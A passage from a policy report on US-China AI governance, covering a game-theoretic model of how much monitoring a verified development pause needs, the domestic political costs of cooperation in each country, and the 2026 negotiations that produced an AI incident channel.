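Each government can pause or advance. The table shows what it gets in Gan's example, before paying for monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and a further 4 to strategic control. If only one country advances, it takes all the control. Otherwise, the two countries share it equally. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

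- **Mutual restraint:** 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- **Unanswered secret advance:** 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- **Race:** 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- **Waiting while the rival advances:** 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, this is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries advance and end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. A country that discovers cheating will prefer to restart its own programme, because 1.0 is better than the 0.6 it gets by holding back alone. This makes its threat to restart believable.

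### The least monitoring that deters and the most that both will pay

Let m be the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if a country cheated, and let w be the response window in months. For the follower's cheating, the window is its catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, which Gan sets at zero in the main example. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for the whole window is e<sup>−mw</sup>. A cheat that escapes gets 3.2, and one that inspectors catch in time gets 1.0. Cheating does not pay if:

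3.2e<sup>−mw</sup> + 1.0(1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or m ≥ 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff from cooperation by 27m. Neither country will join unless the remaining payoff, 2.5 − 27m, is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Deterring cheating requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so the window w must be at least 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing.

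Monitoring can deter cheating in this sense without being likely to catch it. With a 12-month window, the least monitoring that deters has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, so cheating would still succeed about two times in three, even though it is unattractive on average. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for raises that chance to only 49%. To cut cheating's chance of success to 10%, they would have to spend 5.2, more than three times what either gains from the agreement. A cautious defence ministry would probably reject the deal that is acceptable in Gan's model.

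### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's example, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. The capability gap stays constant, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips to use.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the least monitoring that deters | Gain from cooperating | Would both agree? |
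|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9, the last date when both countries would still prefer the agreement to a race. Someone tracking only the countries' best models would see no change.

That date moves a long way with some inputs and hardly at all with others.

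| Change to the example | Last date (month) |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The full-speed climb to AI better than any scientist takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

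If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until near the end of the 36-month pause, when a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, but they have less than that even on the first day.

Matched safety research makes restraint more valuable. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader, risk falls by about a third in Gan's simulation of the pause. Cutting the 10% risk under restraint by the same proportion raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the necessary window to 5.44 months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety work, but the change is still worthwhile if it adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

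### When the rivals are more alike

A follower that relies on its own chips and researchers is harder to hold to an agreement than one that copies the leader. If it starts six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the baseline cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, so an agreement would become possible again.

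When countries have equal capabilities, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is harmless. If a decisive lead requires progress that originally took 12 months at full speed, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if it requires only six months of such progress, the agreement cannot start.

This complicates the argument that a small gap makes cooperation easier, because countries with similar models need much better monitoring before they can safely agree to limits. Plan A would itself narrow the gap between the United States and China. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. China would also gain from the plan's requirement to publish algorithms.

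### Is overtaking a paused rival decisive?

Gan assumes that a follower wins its prize as soon as it passes the leader's frozen AI models. But in the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response still loses the longer race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and gets there first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace.

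The follower's window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to disable the leader's data centres before the pause ends. If only the final winner gains anything, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The leader could cheat too. Gan fixes the follower's window for responding at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and a leader's secret advance becomes decisive after an amount of progress that originally took 12 months, the agreement ends in month 12.4.

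Gan also assumes that a secret programme runs at the follower's normal speed. This fits a government that switches most of its data centres to forbidden work, but inspectors should notice such a switch quickly. A programme on hidden chips would be slower. Astral Codex Ten reports the forecasters' estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The forecasters also estimate that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the 60-point example, a follower with 1.5% of its usual compute would do about 12% of its usual research and need 26 months to catch up instead of 12. With 5% of its usual compute, it would need 22 months.

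The estimates of 26 months and a decade differ partly because they measure the time to different outcomes, and passing a paused rival is easier than gaining a decisive advantage over it. The estimate of hidden chips may also be too low. Koopmanschap and Barten count a million untraced chips, about 5% of the world total. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the forecasters say many of them had different intuitions about covert projects and they remain substantially uncertain. Either way, a good chip register provides time as well as evidence, because it forces a cheat to work slowly.

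### Costs that the model leaves out

The model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes, and Coe and Vaynman consider this exposure the main obstacle to arms control. If each government regards the exposure as a loss of 0.5, a third of its gain from cooperating, it will devote resources worth at most 1.0 to monitoring. The necessary window then rises to 10.3 months, and the agreement ends just before month 6. If the loss is 1.5 or more, no agreement is possible.

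Gan also assumes that every finding of cheating is correct. A false alarm could end a pause that both sides were respecting. If there is a 20% chance of this, whether or not anyone cheats, the expected gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and the agreement lasts only about 12 months. The sensors tested so far raise false alarms far too often for an agreement in which one alarm restarts the race. Inspectors would have to confirm each alarm before either side acted on it, which takes up part of the window.

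The model holds national values fixed, although a new president or a frightening accident could change them suddenly. Even a small difference in expectations matters, because if the leader expects 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the last date falls to month 10.8. However, Gan considers one round of decisions at a time, and governments that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly may have more reason to keep it.

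Even when every condition holds, racing remains a second equilibrium, because a government that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. The model therefore shows that cooperation is possible without showing that governments will choose it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simpler game where each player always develops safely or always unsafely. When the maximum risk from unsafe development is between about 52% and 92%, both kinds of behaviour are stable, and below that range only unsafe development is stable. Within the range, governments need early, visible evidence that the other side is complying, as well as a sound treaty.

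### How the danger changes the result

The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. The scenario behind Gan's model is much more dangerous, with an 80% chance if both sides race and 2.3% if both complete the 36-month pause. At first, this greater danger makes agreement impossible. A leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart such a deadly race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the leader's threat to restart to be believable. The agreement then works until month 10.4.

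If full-speed development by one country carries a 25% risk instead of the scenario's 75%, the threat to restart is believable from the beginning, but avoiding a race is worth less. The agreement then lasts only 0.1 months at the baseline monitoring cost and 5.3 months at half that cost.

The benefit of a pause also depends on whether the first country to finish afterwards can end the danger from the other's AI, for example by defending against it. If it can, a two-year mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%.

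*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about fear as a deterrent. In a nuclear standoff where both sides can retaliate, each survives by waiting, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's AI race, waiting does not make catastrophe less likely, and a worse disaster does not discourage anyone from going ahead. In Gan's model, too, both countries race when nobody is checking, but Gan adds monitoring and a credible response, which let one country's restraint depend on the other's. Warnings about the danger are therefore unlikely to produce a pause without these measures.

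### Should the pause cover chips as well?

Forethought, a research organisation, reaches a similar conclusion about compute but expects time to run out much sooner. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033. The plan's own forecasters estimate that every tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times as fast. With all that compute, including what had been left unused, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

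The difference from Gan is mostly in how much chips speed up research. Under Gan's square-root rule, 10 times as much compute makes research 3.2 times as fast rather than five times, and 100 times as much makes it 10 times as fast rather than 25. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that compute is not the only input. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, more chips will not shorten the wait. This is a good reason to doubt Forethought's suggestion that a year of progress could fit into a day in 2040, but it does not show that the extra chips are harmless.

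Plan A proposes that each country put its data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat, so in Gan's terms the threat would not be credible. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own, and the Americans might already have copied their improved models elsewhere.

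Forethought leans towards pausing hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, growing compute shrinks the window, so this pause would stop the shrinking. The drawbacks are that new software methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do and, as Forethought accepts, that adding compute is probably a safer way to improve AI than inventing methods whose reasoning people cannot read. Parties to Proposal C should still consider limiting their total stock of AI chips as well as the size of a training run, because a limit on runs alone leaves both countries free to build up the chips needed to break it.

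### Setting review dates and notice periods

A detection standard that is adequate when an agreement starts can become inadequate later. In Gan's example, detecting a violation within a year is just fast enough if the follower starts cheating on the first day. If the follower starts in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out. The agreement should therefore require faster detection each year, or end before the follower could overtake the leader faster than inspectors can detect cheating.

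Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new international organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limits to lapse can use the last months to prepare for rapid development afterwards.

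States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months, so that the parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The same delay would be dangerous if a party broke the agreement. If the leader had to wait four months before restarting, Gan's agreement would need a window of 10.9 months and would fail before month 4. The notice period should therefore apply only to withdrawals that are not a response to cheating.

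### Better data for the model

The direction of Gan's results is more reliable than the dates. In every variation that gives a country any time to respond at the start, it has less time two years later because the secret programme has more chips. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses always help. Whether an agreement lasts 19 months, 36 months or no time at all depends on inputs that governments would have to investigate.

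| Input | Gan's main assumption | Evidence that would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| How much the follower copies | 81% of its initial progress | Its speed after American developers restrict access or delay releases |
| How much chips speed up research | Speed rises with the square root of compute | Laboratories' records of progress with different amounts of compute |
| Size of a secret programme | The follower's normal programme | Chip registers and intelligence estimates |
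| Cost and reliability of monitoring | 27 per unit, with no false findings | Long trials on working clusters, with a team trying to cheat |
| Time to respond | None | Exercises in confirming a violation and restarting training |
| What makes a lead decisive | Passing the paused leader | Military studies of what a temporary lead would allow |

Some of these trials can be run without a treaty. The values that governments place on survival and control are harder to estimate, because each government has reasons to misstate its own. Negotiators would have to test a draft agreement against a wide range of values, including the low-risk case in which Gan's agreement lasts about three days.

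## Judging the domestic political cost to each government

Gan's model treats the United States and China as two players, each with clear goals. Real leaders also have to satisfy ministries, companies, legislators and voters who want different things. Domestic political exposure is the political damage a government risks at home by being seen to cooperate, and it can block a proposal that would make both countries safer.

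### The two-level game

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a negotiator as playing two games at once, bargaining with other governments while seeking consent at home. That consent may be formal, such as a legislative vote, or informal, such as an agency's willingness to carry out the deal. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win this consent a country's win-set. A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

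Suppose the two governments are discussing how soon they must warn each other of an incident under Proposal A, the incident channel. American officials would accept any deadline up to 96 hours, after which a warning would be of little use. Chinese officials need at least 72 hours, because reports have to pass through several offices. The two sides can agree on any deadline from 72 to 96 hours. If Congress then insists on 48 hours, no deadline will satisfy both Congress and the Chinese officials, even if the negotiators still agree.

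A small win-set can help a negotiator who can credibly say that the legislature will accept nothing else. But it also makes it more likely that a government will promise something in good faith and then be unable to deliver it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. A rival may mistake this for cheating, and that mistake would be most dangerous under Proposal C, the verified limit on training.

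Foreign pressure can also help a government win support for a deal at home. Putnam's opening case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In both countries, some officials already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted on their own. An AI regulator that wants companies to report incidents could use an international commitment in the same way.

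### Listing who can block a proposal

A planner can identify the people who matter by asking whose signature, staff, information or money the proposal needs, and who could punish the government for going ahead. The table gives an initial list for each proposal.

| Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A: incident channel | President, Treasury, intelligence agencies, companies that report incidents | Party leadership, commerce ministry, internet regulator, security services |
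| B: joint test | Developer, Commerce Department, intelligence agencies, congressional committees | Developer, commerce and industry ministries, internet regulator |
| C: limit on training | Everyone above, the Defense Department, and 34 of 100 senators if it is a treaty | Everyone above, the armed forces and the economic planning agency |

Each additional office that must agree to a joint test makes agreement less likely. If six offices each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six agree is 53%. With ten offices, it is 35%. These figures are only a guide, because real offices influence each other. Leaving hacking out of the test would also help here, because the agencies that guard hacking secrets would have less reason to object.

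### The United States

Donald Trump has said that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States in AI (ABC News, 2026, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*). In September, he told the United Nations that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. That same week, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed the incident channel to China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump's public position evidently does not rule out exchanging warnings, but officials who run the channel cannot count on him to defend it if it becomes unpopular.

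Trump may still be able to win support for an agreement more easily than a president with a dovish reputation. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) explains that dovish presidents face a credibility gap when they propose arms reductions, and can close it by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. Those legislators usually want something in return. When Barack Obama sought Republican votes for the New START nuclear treaty in 2010, he promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons work. A dovish president who wanted Proposal C might have to offer Congress tighter chip controls or more military AI, and either would make China less willing to sign.

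Chip exports have also divided Trump's cabinet. On 13 November, Bessent said that the Treasury and three other departments or offices had wanted for months to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that the decision lay with the Commerce Department. *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* (Catalini and Rugaber) calls this an unusually public rebuke of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

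The dispute became a scandal because some American intelligence officials suspect Megaspeed's head, Alice Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over the affair and then returned. He told senators in December that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony* (Cameron, 2026) describes a backlash in both parties. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

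The affair makes Proposal B, the joint test, harder to defend. CAISI, the American testing institute, is part of the Commerce Department. Senators who think the department was careless about China will probably object if its staff test models with Chinese specialists. Proposal A is safer for now because it came from Bessent, who has taken the tougher side in the dispute.

American AI companies are divided too. Anthropic and OpenAI want the United States to stay ahead, but both call for cooperation with China on safety. Roytburg notes that the extensive testing and verification they propose would be easiest for a few rich companies. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team fend off the attack by OpenAI's models, so the team used an open Chinese model. Companies that depend on open models may therefore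 oppose an agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI support.

#### What American voters think

Voters seem to be less of an obstacle than politicians. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half consider competing with China highly important.

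Public opinion becomes less certain when a poll question mentions falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk losing ground. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a survey in which a majority still chose stricter rules.

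Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reports that 57% of Americans favour friendly cooperation with China and 40% would rather limit its power. But among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, who make up 61% of Republicans, 63% prefer to limit China's power. Other Republicans are more favourable, but at most about 45% of all Republicans would choose cooperation.

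Poll results depend heavily on the question asked, however. In Committee of 100's *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washingtons tough approach* (2026), 63% of Republicans wanted their government to work more closely with China's on matters that affect both countries. People can want to limit a rival's power and still want its help with a shared problem, so a president would do better to present an agreement as protection from dangerous AI than as friendship with China.

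Two other surveys suggest which proposals would be hardest to explain. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that 70% of Americans believe the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its military, so that anything that helps one can help the other. This belief would make a joint test with a Chinese developer harder to defend. But CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 74% favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans and Democrats supported it almost equally. A strict limit may therefore be popular if people understand what it protects them from.

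None of these polls measures how much people care. A president risks less by disappointing a majority that cares little than by disappointing a committee chair who controls an agency's budget.

### China

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so most of their political risk comes from within the party and the state. They also have to avoid appearing to accept second place under American pressure.

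Many people in China read Dario Amodei's September essay that way. The essay called for slower AI development and for measures to widen the American lead. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

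In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's AI governance institute thought Amodei was protecting his company from cheaper Chinese models. Xiao's criticism should worry planners more, because experts at such institutes are among the people most likely to take part in safety talks.

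Some Chinese developers share this distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a popular post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu also regretted the race but felt unable to leave it, since other companies would continue anyway. One viral post is weak evidence of Chinese opinion as a whole, but it suggests that a Chinese official who agreed to an Anthropic-style slowdown could expect criticism from engineers as well as nationalists.

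Despite the anger, the two governments held talks on AI less than two weeks later, the same week Bessent said the United States had proposed the incident channel. Before the talks, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said publicly that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. Beijing seems to object much less to talking about safety than to measures that would hold China back.

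China's economic development goals limit what its government can agree to. In August 2025, its cabinet set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. China has also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, and promotes it to poorer states as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". If China accepted limits that kept models from these partners, it would undermine its offer to share the technology.

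Safety still has official support. In July 2024, the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, using the word *anquan*, which also means security. Several agencies and ministries share responsibility, though. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services for the public, the industry ministry promotes the sector and sets its standards, and the science ministry handles research ethics. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China on global governance, while the Commerce Ministry announced the September dialogue with Washington. Since 2025, a network of research institutions called the China AI Safety and Development Association has acted as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes.

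A foreign government can therefore reach an understanding with one Chinese body and later find that another has to carry it out. For Proposal A, the foreign government should ask which office can order a developer to supply details in the middle of the night, and whether that office took part in the talks.

### Britain, the Paris declaration and the Manchester Compact

Allies have domestic problems with cooperation too. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

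Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Both institutes kept testing models for dangerous abilities, so the new names probably helped protect the work from politicians who disliked the word "safety".

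Britain is now trying to lead again. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, built on four guardrails:

- People keep control of AI and can intervene when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
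- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The first guardrail is a shrewd choice because Xi Jinping has also said that AI must stay under human control, and most Americans agree. The other guardrails are harder. Independent checks could look to Trump like the kind of global scheme he has rejected. The G20 also works by consensus, so one member can block or weaken the text.

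Burnham also has critics in Parliament. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, but members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. If the G20 talks fail, Burnham could end 2027 without an international agreement or a domestic AI law.

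### Ways to lower the cost

An agreement on a narrow subject is easier to defend at home. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent could praise this promise and still insist that American laboratories keep their lead because, he said, it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a narrow promise can miss the most likely danger. This one doesn't cover a civilian model that breaks into a hospital's network.

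Governments also like **reciprocity they can show the public**. In their trade talks, the United States and China have each proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of the other's goods, and anyone can see that the figures match. AI concessions are harder to compare. If each side promised to report ten incidents a year, one might send ten serious warnings and the other ten trivial ones.

Unofficial expert talks let people try out ideas that no government has to defend. In 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, with their governments' knowledge. But participants cannot commit their governments, and Chinese experts may need official approval to attend.

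Secrecy protects such talks until someone reveals them. News of the Geneva meetings came out in January 2024 and did little damage, but a similar leak after the Nvidia affair could do much more. Suppose that announcing talks lowers public support for a government by 2 points, while exposure of secret talks lowers it by 8. Secrecy is the better choice only while the chance of exposure is below 25%. If the risk is 2% a month, the cumulative risk passes 25% in the fifteenth month. A government that starts in secret should therefore decide in advance when to go public.

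Holding talks in a **third country** spares both leaders an awkward visit. Oman hosted secret talks between the United States and Iran that led to an interim nuclear agreement in 2013, though Israel was furious when it learned of them. Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker for AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). China may doubt this, since Britain is an American ally whose institute depends on American companies for access to models. Hosts also face criticism at home. When Rishi Sunak invited China to the first AI safety summit in 2023, his predecessor Liz Truss urged him to withdraw the invitation.

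Cooperation through a technical agency attracts less attention than cooperation through a president's office, but few politicians will defend a programme they have barely heard of. American disease experts worked alongside China's disease control agency for years. In July 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, an American epidemiologist based inside the agency left because Washington was ending the post.

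**Separation from trade disputes** can keep a tariff fight from ending safety work, but only while both sides respect it. The Biden administration wanted to treat climate change as a separate subject, but China's foreign minister warned in 2021 that an oasis surrounded by desert would soon turn to desert. China suspended the climate talks the next year, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng handle both AI and trade, so the separation is already weak. A stricter separation would also stop Washington from offering looser chip controls, which Roytburg names as one of Xi's main requests, in return for a safety promise.

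These methods can conflict. The public cannot see reciprocity in a secret channel, and a technical agency may be unable to make the trade that would win over the other side. For Proposal A, keeping the subject narrow and giving the work to a technical agency probably matter most. Proposal C is too large to keep secret, so leaders would have to argue for it openly.

### Do talks mainly help the rival?

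Critics of dialogue argue that a rival can benefit from talks without signing anything. Its officials learn what the other side fears and how it tests for danger. The other government may also delay some measures to avoid disrupting the talks.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether the US delays action to protect relations with China. Trump suggested that this was the reason for the delay over Megaspeed and, if so, it is what critics fear. But the November rule on rented chips came out just before Trump met Xi.

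Former American officials reply that the United States learns from talks too. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience that dialogue shows where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded and failed. Chow quotes her as saying that without dialogue, Americans would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

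This is a good answer to a sceptical senator, but a sceptical official in Beijing could use it to argue against attending. Amodei's essay had the same problem. He reassured Americans that they could slow down without losing their lead, and Chinese readers saw a plan to contain their country. Putnam calls the effect of foreign pressure on domestic politics "reverberation", and it can help or hurt a deal. Supporters should therefore assume that the other government will read whatever they say at home.

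The critics' case is weakest against Proposal A, because both countries keep developing AI while officials discuss a warning line. It is much stronger against Proposal C if the leader holds back during negotiations and the follower does not. The leader could reduce that risk by setting a deadline for the talks and not promising restraint until both sides sign.

### Signs that support is failing

Support often fades before anyone cancels an agreement. The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Joe Biden left office. A missed meeting is an early warning, especially if neither side proposes a new date. Another is a change in who attends, such as diplomats with prepared statements replacing the engineers who could answer questions.

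Other signs appear in domestic politics. Legislators may add a clause to a budget law that forbids spending on the work, as US legislators did with NASA. An agency may ask for another legal review before sharing information it used to share freely. Ministers may stop mentioning the agreement, or contradict each other about what it requires. It is also a bad sign if the project depends on one official who is losing influence.

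Hostile newspaper articles are weaker evidence, as the Global Times editorial showed. It is more worrying when a government links safety talks to another dispute. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

Planners can prepare for such a break by agreeing which work will continue when ministers stop meeting. For Proposal A, technical staff could keep testing the line every month. For Proposal B, each institute could finish its own tests and hold the results until both are ready to exchange them. Proposal C would need a stricter rule, because a government that shuts out inspectors during a political quarrel could be using it to hide a training run.

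## Setting up an incident channel: the United States and China in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to carry out only one of the three sample proposals, Proposal A, a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Reaching that agreement took more than two years of occasional talks, and by early December 2026 they had not publicly explained how the channel would work.

### From Geneva to Beijing

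American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI elsewhere in its nuclear forces, for example to detect incoming missiles, and the leaders announced no way to verify compliance.

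The next attempt began when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations discussed guardrails and planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. According to Lawder, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead.

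Accounts differ on how much the leaders settled in Beijing. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the leaders agreed to start a dialogue between governments, while Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it. Bessent expected discussions on the protocol within four to eight weeks. The first official talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term came four months later. Chen (2026) reported on them in advance in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

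### The September agreement

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at the headquarters of JPMorgan in Manhattan. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Greer ruled out discussing chip controls, the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Chinese confirmed that AI had come up but did not publicly respond to the proposal.

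The meeting took place twelve days after three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China had called the accusation groundless. Both sides evidently wanted the meeting enough to hold it despite the dispute.

China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and national security officials had led the earlier talks in Geneva. Moving AI into the trade talks probably helped, because Bessent and He already met regularly. But trade negotiators do not normally have engineers on duty at night to respond to an incident.

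Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published separate accounts of the summit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with its next exchange in November. The White House announced both but called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese ministry's list uses only "AI".

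Neither announcement promised much else about AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from growing.

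### What the two governments have confirmed

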